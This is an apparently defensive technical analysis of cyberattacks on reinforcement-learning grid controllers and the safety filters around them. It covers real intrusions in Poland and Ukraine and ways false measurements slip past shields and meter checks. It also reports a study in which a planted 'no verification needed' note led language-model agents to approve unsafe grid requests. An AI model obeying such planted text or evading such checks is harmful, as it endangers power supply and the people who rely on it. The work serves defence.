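Few published accounts describe RL controllers on real grids. The most concrete describes a prototype in China, and the topology tool that the Dutch grid operator uses contains no RL. Intruders have broken into real grid equipment in Ukraine and Poland, and the records of those break-ins give some idea of what the intruders could have done to a learned controller.

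### A prototype in the Jiangsu control centre

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Grid Mind, an RL agent meant to control a grid's voltage autonomously. Shi and Wang, who worked at GEIRI North America, a research institute in San Jose, California, presented it in *Grid Mind* (June 2019) as a way to cope with rapid swings from solar power and major faults.

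*On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, from 2020, describes a software prototype in the control centre of the State Grid company that serves Jiangsu, a province on China's east coast. Its developers trained agents with SAC to keep voltages in range and reduce transmission losses without overloading lines. The software exchanged data with the company's energy management system every five minutes. The abstract doesn't mention Grid Mind, so it's unclear whether the two are the same program.

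It's also unclear what "deployed" means here. The evidence is numerical studies on actual snapshots of the grid, which a program can produce by reading live data and calculating what its action would have changed, without moving any equipment. The abstract doesn't say whether operators carried out the agent's suggestions or whether the software could send commands itself. For an attacker, whether it could send commands is the most important fact about the system, because if the software only gives advice, a person can still reject a bad suggestion caused by false readings.

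A well-trained agent needed less than 20 milliseconds to choose an action. With five minutes between exchanges, an operator or a second program would have plenty of time to check each action. The training method is more worrying because it combined offline training with periodic online training, and a controller that keeps learning in service is open to the reward poisoning described for microgrids.

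Four years later, *Implementing Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Grid Voltage Control in Real-World Power Systems* (2024) still called practical deployment "nascent" and found little empirical research on how such controllers perform in complex real settings. The obstacles it lists include incomplete data and unreliable behaviour during disturbances, both of which an attacker could make worse.

### What European operators use

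TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, has a tool called GridOptions that recommends substation changes. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, from 2024, which covers nine substations in a congested part of the 110-kilovolt grid. Each evening, operators check whether the next day's forecast flows would overload any equipment. The tool calculates the flows for every substation arrangement within its limits, filters out most of the arrangements and searches for good sequences of the rest. Relatively simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. The operators decide which plan to use, if any.

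The tool has no learned policy for an attacker to poison or copy, although the paper lists "Artificial Intelligence" among its keywords. False data could still mislead it, but an attacker would have to corrupt the forecasts and grid model it works from in advance. Falsifying a live meter reading would have little effect on the next day's plan.

TenneT also found that new plans every day took too long to compute and could overwhelm operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan before they can use it. In the first deployment, it therefore gave them a fixed shortlist, to be updated perhaps once a month after staff had evaluated the new entries. The shortlist also helps with security, because corrupted forecasts could make a poor plan look attractive but couldn't introduce one that staff hadn't evaluated.

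TenneT's later work makes RL look less necessary for this job. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents an exact method that lists every plan offering a best trade-off between four goals: low line loading after any single failure, few extra busbars, few changes and few hours away from the normal layout. For one highly congested day on the Dutch grid, the method took under three minutes once the flow calculations were done, and it found plans with few changes and no calculated overloads that an evolutionary search had missed. It relies on fixed limits on the number of changes and extra busbars, and its simplified flow equations don't check voltage or stability. But a utility that can wait several minutes for a complete list of the best plans has little reason to train a policy that might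 miss some of them.

Operators elsewhere have similar amounts of time. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026), which describes another search method that doesn't use RL, gives the time for manual topology planning as around 45 minutes in Germany and under 30 minutes in Belgium. It leaves any further safety studies to the operators.

RL remains mostly a research project at these companies. *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark whose developers include staff of RTE, National Grid ESO in Britain and 50Hertz in Germany, reports that existing RL methods struggle with the complexity, randomness and hard physical limits of real grids. RTE and TenneT also contribute to AINETUS, an open-source assistant from LF Energy that uses Grid2Op to train and validate its RL agents. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes moving the AI4REALNET assistant from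 simulation to real operation as a future goal of the project.

An Austrian project is closer to a product. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) powered grid operation decision support system*, an entry in the database of the Austrian research funding agency FFG, describes a tool for planning and congestion management, with funding from April 2024 to April 2026. Another FFG entry covers a grid tool whose developers published part of their method with TenneT specialists. It describes the result as a research prototype that isn't ready for a control room.

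Progress has been slow, perhaps partly because operators seldom use topology control of any kind. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) calls its use "minimal" and adds that RL models often learn to do nothing, because the default layout is mostly satisfactory and better ones are rare.

| System | Date | Task | RL? | Advises or acts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
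| Grid Mind | 2019 | Voltage | Yes | Designed to act | Its developers |
| Jiangsu prototype | 2020 | Voltage and losses | Yes | Unclear | Its developers |
| GridOptions | 2024 | Next-day line loading | No | Advises | TenneT and partners |
| Austrian RL tool | 2024–2026 | Topology planning | Yes | Advises | Funding agency |
| AINETUS | Undated | Control-room assistance | Yes, in simulation | Advises | LF Energy |
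| Xiong'an dispatching system | 2026 | Dispatch | Unclear | Unclear | State media |

The last row shows how hard it can be to tell RL from other grid AI. People's Daily Online's *China's Xiong'an New Area develops AI-based smart grid dispatching system* (2026) includes photographs of substations and a control room, but "AI-based" could mean a forecast, a search program or a learned controller. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* reports that grid operators already use AI to monitor lines and isolate faults, neither of which requires RL. It also describes two building applications that have begun to come online, one that adjusts heating and cooling and one that moves demand to cheaper hours. CityLearn agents train for much the same work, but RAND doesn't identify which methods the commercial products use.

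The table may omit some controllers in use, because a manufacturer could sell an inverter or a building controller with a learned policy inside and never publish a paper about it.

### The Polish attacks of December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold, snowy weather, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturing company. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* a month later. In August 2026, its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* added a second, smaller heat and power plant to the list of targets.

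At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through internet-facing firewalls that didn't require a second proof of identity. These firewalls protected the substations that connect the farms to the distribution grid. Each substation contains a remote terminal unit (RTU), which reports measurements to the grid operator and passes on the operator's commands. Many devices still had their default passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware onto some RTUs and deleted the files on others. In two cases they also disabled protection relays.

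The grid operators lost communication with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating power. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to create a risk of interrupting generation. Even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid at the time.

An attacker who can replace an RTU's firmware could probably also replace a learned controller's policy file on a similar device. Some of the RTUs in the firmware attack could check an update's digital signature before accepting it, but none had the check switched on, and a software flaw would have let an attacker bypass it. Signing policy files, one of the protections suggested for microgrids, could fail in the same two ways.

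The large plant supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. Months before the attack, intruders were in its network stealing passwords and looking for industrial control systems, although CERT Polska couldn't fully confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. On the day of the attack, the attackers released a wiper, a program that destroys data. Security software stopped it after it had started on more than 100 machines. The attackers also overwrote parts of some server disks by hand.

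The attackers did more physical damage at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They reached it from a wind farm, whose backup link to the grid operator ran over a private mobile-data network that let any connected device contact any other. One of those devices was a controller at the heat and power plant, again with a default password. CERT Polska believes this was the first real attack to use such a route. Its surveys found that the same network configuration is common in Poland.

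The intruders explored the plant's network from 18 December. On 29 December they switched several industrial controllers to "stop" and set passwords to keep the staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down. Staff started to reset the controllers and load backups about half an hour later, while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

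CERT Polska traced the attackers' infrastructure to a group that, according to The Hacker News (2026), analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack to a different group with moderate confidence.

### Ukraine and Caracas

In December 2015, intruders who had broken into three regional Ukrainian distribution companies opened breakers remotely through the companies' own control systems, cutting power to roughly 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later, malware sent commands to breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour.

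The attackers at the Polish wind and solar farms took the cruder approach of wrecking RTUs. Once an RTU was wrecked, the grid operator couldn't use it to control the farm, but the attackers couldn't use it to send further commands or false measurements either.

The claim that a cyberattack caused the January 2026 blackout in Caracas is unconfirmed, so the case is not yet reliable evidence of what grid intrusions can do. The blackout coincided with a US military operation, and physical damage to lines or substations could also have cut the power. To confirm a cyberattack, investigators would need the kind of evidence CERT Polska had, such as logs, damaged devices and an attack route they can reconstruct.

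### What the intruders could have done to an RL controller

None of these attackers is known to have encountered a learned controller. The table describes how useful their access would have been against one.

| Intrusion | What the attackers reached | Use against an RL controller |
|---|---|---|
| Polish wind and solar farms | Devices that pass on measurements and commands | Both, but only at those sites |
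| Large Polish plant | Computer network, passwords, stolen data | Neither shown; possibly a copy of the policy |
| Smaller Polish plant | Industrial controllers and the plant's SCADA screens | Commands, perhaps measurements |
| Ukraine, 2015 | The operators' control systems | Commands |
| Ukraine, 2016 | Breakers at one substation | Commands |

In most of these cases the attackers could issue commands or stop equipment, so a better-trained policy would have made little difference. If an RL controller had been coordinating the smaller Polish plant, it could have sent a command for more power from the steam turbine with no effect, because the machine that should have carried it out had stopped.

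If the distribution operator had been running an RL voltage controller that read measurements from all 30 wind and solar farms, the controller would have lost those readings on the same day. The effect would depend on how the software fills the gaps. If it repeats the last value, the policy receives readings that never change. If it enters zeros, the policy receives the kind of input that may have caused the collapse in the test by Tjhay and colleagues. The attackers in the Polish incident might have triggered such a failure without knowing that the controller existed.

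Deliberately misleading the controller would have taken more work, because the attackers would have had to keep the RTUs running, alter the values they reported and know how the policy would react. But the attackers entered the smaller plant's network 11 days before they struck, which gave them time to study it. A controller that acts every five minutes would make about 3,200 decisions in that time. Someone who recorded those decisions and the readings could start training a copy of the controller, although 11 days might include few of the stressed periods that matter most.

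### When misleading a policy is worth the trouble

An attacker can compare two routes. Let $p_c$ be the chance of gaining control of commands and $D_c$ the damage that those commands would do. Let $p_m$ be the chance of gaining control of measurements, $q$ the chance that false measurements push the policy into a harmful action, and $D_m$ the damage from that action. On expected damage alone, misleading the policy is the better choice if

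$$p_m\,q\,D_m>p_c\,D_c.$$

Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of altering measurements and a 5% chance of reaching commands, and that false readings cause harm through the policy one time in four (invented numbers). The attacker then has a 10% chance of causing harm through the policy and a 5% chance through commands. If both routes do equal damage, altering measurements is the better choice for the attacker.

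But the same break-in often provides both kinds of access. Then $p_m$ and $p_c$ are equal, and the condition reduces to $qD_m>D_c$. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, misleading the policy only makes sense if it does more damage than direct commands would. An intruder who can already open the breakers that the policy controls can open them in the most damaging order without computing any gradients. The attackers in Ukraine in 2015 were in roughly this position.

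An attacker gains more by deceiving a policy when it controls equipment the attacker can't reach. An intruder in one wind farm's systems can disconnect that farm, with little effect on the grid. But if a central controller uses the farm's voltage readings to set transformers and capacitor banks across a district, false readings could affect all of them. Polish distribution operators typically require such sites to communicate over serial links, which makes it harder for an intruder to break into the operator's own network. The links still have to carry measurements, though, and a false measurement in the right format looks the same as a real one.

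The farm's false readings would also mislead a conventional central controller, so the extra risk from a learned policy depends on how strongly it reacts to a few bad values. The earlier experiments gave conflicting results on this, so a utility would have to test its own controller with all the readings from one site falsified together. That test would be closer to what happened in Poland than one with small errors spread over the entire grid.

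An attacker may also prefer to attack through the policy because this is harder to recognise. A command from an intruder's session can leave traces in a log. When a misled controller issues a harmful command, it comes from the expected software and channel, and an investigator could easily attribute it to poor training.

### Why a clean record would prove little

None of the intrusions above is a confirmed attack on an RL grid controller. Even if there had never been one, that would say little about safety while so few are in service. Suppose attacks on each controller occur at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, independently of one another, and that investigators recognise a share $d$ of them. The chance of seeing no recognised attack in $n$ controller-years is

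$$P(0)=e^{-\lambda d n}.$$

Setting this to 5% gives the highest attack rate that a clean record can't rule out with 95% confidence, $\lambda\approx 3/(dn)$. Five controllers running for four years each would provide 20 controller-years. If investigators recognised every attack, a clean record would still be compatible with up to 0.15 attacks per controller-year, or about one attack per controller every seven years. If they recognised only half, the limit would double.

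The smaller Polish plant shows why $d$ may be well below 1. Contractors were doing maintenance that morning, so the company assumed that one of their engineers had made a mistake and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day. The investigation took more than three months, partly because the attackers had damaged the device they used to get in and the staff had erased the controllers' logs when resetting them. Replacing a suspect RL policy with a backup could destroy evidence in the same way unless someone first saved the old policy file and its recorded inputs.

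The rate is unlikely to stay constant, either. Attackers have little to gain from studying a type of controller that hardly anyone uses, but they would have more to gain if a manufacturer installed the same policy in a hundred thousand inverters.

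## Limits and checks placed around the controller's actions

A utility can limit the harm its controller does when an attack succeeds, even though it can't know how often attackers will target the controller. Adversarial training and clean training data are meant to improve the policy. Safe RL, a family of methods for keeping a controller within set limits, also includes checks that work when the policy is bad. Most of these checks use the same measurements as the policy, so false data may cause both to fail.

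### What each design guarantees

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the controller breaks a limit during training. For voltages that should stay within 5% of nominal, the reward becomes

$$r-\lambda c,\qquad c=\sum_i\max\big(|v_i-1|-0.05,\;0\big),$$

where $v_i$ is the voltage at bus $i$ as a fraction of nominal and $\lambda$ sets the price of a violation. If $\lambda$ is too small, the policy may accept violations because they save money. A refinement called Lagrangian relaxation raises $\lambda$ during training for as long as violations exceed an allowance. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, count both among the methods that encourage a policy to respect limits but can't guarantee it. Nothing checks the action once the controller is in service.

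Some versions limit only the average violation, which can allow a serious one. For example, an average allowance of 0.001 over 100 steps would permit a voltage of 1.15 in one step if the other 99 had no violation.

Projection corrects the action itself, replacing a proposed action $a$ with the nearest permitted one:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}\|a'-a\|^2 .$$

One kind of check reduces orders that exceed a limit. If the policy tells a battery to discharge at 70 megawatts but the local line has room for only 50, the check lowers the order to 50. Another kind, called a safety filter or shield, simulates the proposed action and blocks it if the result would break a limit. Blocking suits line switching, where it may not be possible to reduce the action slightly.

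A designer can also restrict the policy to forms that come with a proof of stability. The proof relies on a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the desired state that has to shrink at every step. Take an invented controller that corrects a fraction $k$ of the voltage deviation $x$ that it reads, where the reading contains an error $e$:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-k\,(x_t+e).$$

With $e=0$, $x^2$ shrinks at every step for any $k$ between 0 and 2, so training can set $k$ anywhere in that range. With a constant false $e$, the controller is still stable, as promised, but the voltage settles at the wrong value, $x=-e$.

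In a simplex architecture, an operator keeps a conventional controller ready and switches to it when a monitor detects trouble. This helps against poisoning and backdoors because the conventional controller is not trained.

| Design | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in training | None for any single action | – |
| Projection | The action is a permitted one | Accurate grid model and readings; a permitted action exists |
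| Safety filter | No action with a predicted violation | Accurate grid model and readings; the simulation looks far enough ahead |
| Stability built into the policy | The grid settles after a disturbance | The grid behaves as the proof assumes; accurate readings |
| Conventional fallback | Control returns to a known method | The monitor notices in time; the fallback can cope with the state it takes over |

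Su and colleagues point out that limits on the controller's actions are easy to enforce, while limits on the resulting state are hard because the grid responds nonlinearly. Action limits also help against attackers, because a controller that can't move a voltage setting by more than 0.01 per step will obey that limit whatever its sensors show. An attacker could still cause a large change through many small steps, so the setting's total range needs a limit too.

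### How a false reading gets past a filter

In an invented example, the voltage limit is 1.05 times nominal, and the controller proposes an action that would raise the voltage by 0.015. The true voltage is 1.048, but an attacker has changed the reading to 1.028.

| | Filter using the falsified reading | Filter using a separate trusted meter |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage before the action | 1.028 | 1.048 |
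| Predicted voltage after it | 1.043 | 1.063 |
| Decision | Permit | Refuse |
| True voltage afterwards | 1.063 | 1.048 |

Both filters use the same correct model of what the action does. The first prediction is too low by 0.020, which is the error in the reading. A filter of this type can therefore let the voltage exceed the limit by as much as the largest reading error that gets past the data checks.

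A safety margin of 0.02 would also have blocked the action, since 1.043 is above 1.03. But it would block every harmless action that ends between 1.03 and 1.05, which could be most harmless actions on a heavily used grid.

### A filter in the competition simulator

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tests a filter in Grid2Op that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its thermal limit. The filter then searches a short prepared list for the safe action closest to the rejected one. Many competition agents simulate their actions to pick the best candidate, whereas this filter can overrule the policy.

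Runs lasted at most 200 steps. On a 14-bus grid without attacks, the averages over 30 runs were:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading |
|---|---|---|
| RL (PPO) | 164.3 | 0.92 |
| RL with filter | 187.6 | 0.89 |
| Random actions with filter | 102.1 | 0.96 |

In the last row, a filter that rejects every action with a predicted overload still didn't keep the grid running when the proposed actions were random. An action can be safe one step ahead but leave the grid with no good next action. A poisoned policy could presumably bring down a grid this way without proposing any action the filter would block.

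When Malik also forced line outages, the unfiltered policy lasted under 50 steps on average. The filter helped but often overruled the policy, which suggests that the policy had learned little about how to handle outages. A two-level design, in which the learned policy proposes a general goal and a lower layer enforces the limits, lasted the full 200 steps with few interventions.

The experiment used only true readings, so it didn't test the filter against false data. The claim that the design transfers to a large unfamiliar grid also needs checking, because the paper describes that grid as having 59 lines in one passage and 118 buses in another, and those numbers belong to two different competition grids.

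### Batteries trained to answer a worst-case attack

Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks*, build the limits into training instead of checking each action in service. Their September 2025 study has three levels:

1. An optimiser schedules the generators at the lowest cost.
2. A simulated attacker reduces the output of up to four generators, choosing the reductions that do the most damage to costs, line loadings and voltages.
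3. An RL policy controls batteries to bring the grid back within its limits.

During training, the controller carries out a mixture of the policy's own action and its projection onto the permitted set:

$$a_{\text{final}}=\beta\,a+(1-\beta)\,a_{\text{safe}}.$$

$\beta$ starts at 0 and reaches 1 about halfway through training, so the policy gradually has to act without correction. Training is strictly safe only while $\beta=0$, although the paper claims it is safe throughout. In the battery example above, a $\beta$ of 0.25 gives $0.25\times70+0.75\times50=55$ megawatts on a line with room for 50, an overload that does no harm in a simulator.

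The team tested the policy on standard grids of 30 and 57 buses. It met every limit in every test and took 0.21 milliseconds per decision. Its costs differed from the optimiser's by 5.2% on average on the smaller grid and 2.04% on the larger one. In one case the attack pushed a line that normally carried no more than about 35 megawatts to roughly 252, and the batteries brought it back within its limit. The main problem in that case was the overloaded line, since the lowest voltage was 0.97, within the permitted range.

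The finished policy runs without projection, so its perfect test record is weaker assurance of safety than an enforced limit. The paper gives the number of tests as 5,000 in one place and 500 in another. With no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.06% for 5,000 tests or 0.6% for 500, at 95% confidence. These bounds apply only to conditions like those in the tests. There was also little risk of the batteries running out of charge, because each stored 1,000 megawatt-hours and could deliver its maximum of 80 megawatts for over 12 hours.

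The projection is dropped for speed. Solving the battery problem directly required 817 times as much computation as the policy. If that is a ratio of running times, the direct solution took about 0.17 seconds. On grids of this size, a utility that can wait a second for each decision could use the optimiser and have it enforce the limits every time, although solving the problem for a national grid would take longer.

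The simulated attacker can cut generation but can't alter the measurements, so the policy receives accurate readings of voltages, power injections and battery charge. An attacker who has broken into several power stations might well falsify their readings too, and the study doesn't show how the policy would respond.

### Checking against meters the attacker doesn't control

The obvious remedy is the trusted meter from the invented example. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, November 2026) measures how well it works on a simulated 123-bus distribution grid with 26 solar installations. Each request is to let some of the installations produce more power, which raises the voltage. A checking program estimates the grid's state, simulates the request and approves it if every voltage stays within limits. To make the test demanding, Xia had nearly all of the 1,654 requests end close to the limit.

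The attacker controls the data that the solar installations report through a cloud service. A distribution grid has few other meters to check these reports against, so the attacker can easily lower the estimated voltage through false data injection.

| Check | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests refused without attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
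| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Second reading from the solar installations | 94% | 3% |
| Independent meters and a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

A second reading from the same source hardly helps because the attacker falsifies that one too. The independent check takes readings from up to four customers' smart meters and adds the predicted voltage rise to each:

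$$y_j+\Delta\hat v_j\le 1.05 .$$

Here $y_j$ is the reading from meter $j$ and $\Delta\hat v_j$ is the voltage rise that the grid model predicts there. The program picks the places with the largest predicted rise rather than those with the highest estimated voltage, because an attacker could keep the dangerous spot off the list by lowering the estimate there. In the experiment, picking by estimated voltage raised unsafe approvals from 3.2% to 15%.

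The check's accuracy also depends on how the program uses the readings. When Xia fed the same four readings into state estimation, the false data largely outweighed them. With both methods tuned to refuse safe requests at the same rate, state estimation let through 32% of unsafe requests, while the direct comparison let through 8%.

The trial step deals with errors in the grid model. The program carries out a quarter or half of the requested action and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction. Suppose the true voltage is 1.030 and the model predicts that an action will raise it by 0.015, but the true rise is 0.025. Even with a perfect meter, the filter would permit the action, and the voltage would end at 1.055. A half-size trial would raise the voltage by 0.0125 instead of the predicted 0.0075, revealing the error while the voltage was still 1.0425.

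In one test, the operator's records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase (one of three sets of wires). The ordinary check approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the independent check approved 12%. The independent check still missed some partly because the smart meters' locations came from the same faulty records, so the meters weren't fully independent.

Xia then let the attacker adapt. The attacker reported that an installation was already close to its maximum output, which made the model predict almost no further voltage rise, and 87% of unsafe requests passed the independent check. A trusted voltage reading therefore isn't enough if the attacker can influence another number in the calculation. Predicting the rise from the operator's own commands stopped this attack. The best adapted attack after that got 20% of unsafe requests through, but only 1.7% of those that would exceed the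 limit by more than 0.5%.

### What carries over from language-model agents to RL

Xia's paper is about agents built on large language models, but the main experiment tested every check on the same list of requests, and the results did not depend on what had proposed them. They should therefore also apply to an RL controller that makes similar voltage changes.

When the language models had access to the independent meters, they usually chose to read them. Without an added misleading note, none of their decisions under false data caused a violation in 174 unsafe requests. However, a planted note saying that no verification was needed led two of the three models to approve unsafe requests. An ordinary RL policy receives a fixed set of inputs and can't choose to read other meters, so the operator has to put the check outside the policy and make it compulsory.

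An RL controller also acts repeatedly. If each unsafe proposal had an independent 3.1% chance of approval, a misled policy that made 20 of them would have at least one approved 47% of the time. (The real chances aren't independent, because meter errors persist from one reading to the next.) A refusal should therefore count as a warning, and several in a row would be a good reason to switch to the fallback.

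The trial step works only for actions that can be taken partially. An operator can release half of a solar farm's extra output but can't half-open a transmission line, so topology control would have to rely on the meters and the model alone.

### Shuffling the sensors' identities

An operator can also make the existing readings harder to falsify. *ROAM*, the October 2026 moving-target defence mentioned earlier, does this for phasor measurement units, which report voltages and currents 30 to 60 times a second. A device that collects their readings swaps the sensors' identity labels before sending the data on, and the control room reverses the swap. An attacker who alters the readings labelled 3 and 7 may be altering those of two other sensors. The false values then disagree with the rest, so bad-data detection may catch them.

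The control room can use a secret key to match the shuffled readings to their sensors in under 2 milliseconds. It can also do this without a key, by predicting each sensor's value and comparing the predictions with the arriving readings, but that takes about 90 milliseconds. Using the key for some sensors and predictions for the others takes about 18 milliseconds. An RL agent decides which sensors to shuffle and how many to recover by each method.

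With the key-based method on a 14-bus grid, the share of false readings that reached their intended sensor undetected fell from 30.6% without shuffling to 0.9% with every sensor shuffled. This measure excludes undetected errors that land on the wrong sensor. Even with full shuffling, about 15% of the sensors that received false data escaped detection. False data on any sensor could mislead an RL controller that reads them all, although the attacker would no longer control the result.

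Shuffling the sensors can be worse than having no defence if an attacker steals the key. When a fifth of the sensors were shuffled and the attacker had the key, the share of stealthy attacks rose to 46.2%, because the faulty unscrambling moved some false values back to their targets.

The trained defender kept stealthy attacks below 3% in simulations of up to 118 buses. On a hardware test bed, the detection rate reached 83.2% by the end of the session. The defender reshuffled the labels every three seconds, and the control software took 78 milliseconds on average, and 383 at worst, to start using the new ones. That delay wouldn't affect topology control, but it might affect a fast voltage controller.

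Detecting an attack doesn't restore the true data. On a 57-bus grid, with an attacker that had learned to exploit the defence, stealthy attacks became slightly rarer, but the error in the recovered readings at the targeted sensors rose from about 32% to 58%. A controller that acts on recovered readings could therefore perform badly even when the detection figures are excellent.

Shuffling also comes too late to stop some attacks. If an intruder alters a reading at the sensor or on its way to the collecting device, the false value already has the right label, so the control room will put it back where the attacker wanted it. *ROAM* lists that part of the network as a possible point of attack, but shuffling at the collecting device can protect only the data sent on from there.

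### Line limits and oscillations

A filter can have perfect readings and still check the wrong thing. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained two kinds of RL agent on a nine-bus grid in their August 2026 study. The first kind earned rewards for keeping lines within their thermal limits, including after the loss of any one line. The second kind also earned rewards for damping, which determines how quickly oscillations die out. The damping ratio of an oscillation is

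$$\zeta=\frac{-\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\omega^2}},$$

where $\sigma$ is its rate of growth (negative if it shrinks) and $\omega$ its frequency. Below zero, the oscillation grows.

Across 500 load patterns, both kinds of agent almost eliminated overloads. The thermal-only agents got whatever damping the loads produced. The others achieved markedly more damping, largely by adjusting the generators' voltage settings, which the thermal-only agents did not change.

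In the best case, damping reached 15.37%, compared with 7.78% under a simple policy that acts only when there is an overload or when losing a single line would cause one. At those values, an oscillation shrinks to 38% of its size after one cycle instead of 61%. In 20 cases the team examined, the better-damped grid could also withstand a longer short circuit before the generators fell out of step.

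The study shows that line loadings are a poor indicator of damping. Malik's filter, which checks line loadings, could therefore approve an action that leaves the grid poorly damped, and an attacker who knew this could look for such actions. The study includes no attacks, however, and doesn't report that a thermal-only agent made the grid unstable. Adding damping to the filter would require a dynamic model of the generators and their controls as well as the power-flow model.

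### Delay, blocked actions and errors in the model

Getting trustworthy data can take much longer than the check itself. Xia's meter comparison takes about 0.2 milliseconds to compute, but requesting readings from smart meters takes minutes. That delay is acceptable for hourly voltage settings but leaves little margin for five-minute topology control. Emergency load shedding has to happen within seconds, so it would need a trusted meter already connected to the controller and fixed limits on how much load the controller can shed.

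More meters catch more attacks but also block more safe actions. In Xia's experiment, going from one meter to sixteen cut unsafe approvals from 19% to 0.2% and raised wrong refusals from 11% to 37%. Most wrong refusals happen very close to the limit. With four meters and no trial step, the check refused 56% of safe requests that ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those more than 0.75% away. The check would therefore rarely block safe actions on a grid with spare capacity, but would block them more often on grids already running near their limits, which have the most to gain from a clever controller.

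Blocking an action can be unsafe. Suppose line A is carrying 103% of its limit and the controller proposes to shift some power to line B, which would go from 85% to 95%. If an attacker makes B appear to be at 92%, the filter predicts 102% and blocks the shift, so A stays overloaded. The attacker can therefore stop a correct action without deceiving the policy. The operator has to plan what happens after an action is blocked, and a conventional fallback that uses the same false reading may also leave A overloaded.

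All the checks that predict a result depend on the grid model. Xia cites an earlier safety gate, TwinGridShield, that accepted 30% of unsafe actions when the recorded line ratings were 20% too high. Su and colleagues warn that a controller that stays within its limits in theory may exceed them on a real grid because the model and the grid differ. *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (Jin, 2025), a survey of safe RL, lists uncertainty, large grids and integration with existing equipment among the remaining challenges.

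Developers often use the same simulator to train the policy and run the filter. If a thermal limit in that simulator is falsified, the policy can learn to overload equipment, and the filter will approve the overload. A filter built from separately maintained records might reject it.

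## Safeguards proposed by grid operators and authorities

Few grid operators seem to have published safeguards written for RL controllers. Most of the advice comes from outside the industry and covers AI or industrial control in general. Nine government agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote the most relevant guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes how the Texas grid operator uses machine learning and where it might use more.

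Neither document is binding. The mandatory security rules for large North American grids are the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which NERC writes and the federal energy regulator, FERC, approves. Many industrial companies also follow IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of control systems.

| Document | Written by | Binding? | Mentions RL? |
|---|---|---|---|
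| Guidance on AI in OT | CISA and eight partner agencies | No | Once, as a type of machine learning |
| ERCOT's review | A grid operator | No | Lists possible uses, but no safeguards specific to RL |
| CIP standards | NERC, with FERC's approval | Yes, for the bulk power system | Not aimed at AI |
| IEC 62443 | International standards bodies | Only where a law or contract requires it | Not aimed at AI |

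### What grid operators propose for themselves

ERCOT manages about 90% of the electricity demand in Texas. Its general list of uses for RL includes voltage and frequency control, relieving overloaded lines and restoring power after a blackout, but its plans for its own control room are more modest. It already uses machine learning to forecast battery charge and the demand of large flexible customers, and it is developing a tool to find errors in market prices. Its possible future projects include RL mostly as one candidate method for improving forecasts or speeding up calculations.

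One obstacle ERCOT lists is that data nobody considered sensitive may need stronger protection once software uses them for critical decisions. Such protection would help against false measurements. One example is the weather feed that many battery controllers might share. ERCOT warns that the extra protection can add cost and complexity. ERCOT also says that few of its staff are ready to develop machine-learning software, which suggests that a utility might depend on a vendor to test a learned controller as well as to build it.

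ERCOT puts a lot of hope in explainable AI, a group of methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a decision. With these methods, an operator could see that one low voltage reading accounted for most of a surprising recommendation and check that meter, but the methods can't show whether the reading was correct. In their joint guidance, CISA and its partner agencies encourage operators to explore such tools but call it an open question whether they are adequate for OT.

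PJM, which runs a large grid in the eastern United States, reports from its own trials that AI has enormous potential but will take time to fulfil it (*Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The most concrete safeguard from a utility may be TenneT's fixed shortlist of substation plans. TenneT's tool does not use RL, but a similar list could confine an RL agent to plans that staff have already evaluated.

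### Mandatory rules and the equipment they miss

The CIP standards classify control equipment by how much harm its failure could do to the grid, with stricter requirements for medium- and high-impact systems. An RL controller in a large control room would probably face strict rules on access, software changes and recovery. But NERC (2026) found that most of the OT behind generation, transmission and balancing is now outside the medium- and high-impact categories. It reports that the grid increasingly depends on low-impact systems, outside companies that operate equipment, and newly registered owners of solar, wind and battery sites. The standards do not cover home batteries or most distribution equipment. Many of the RL controllers in the attack experiments would therefore be subject to the weakest mandatory rules or none.

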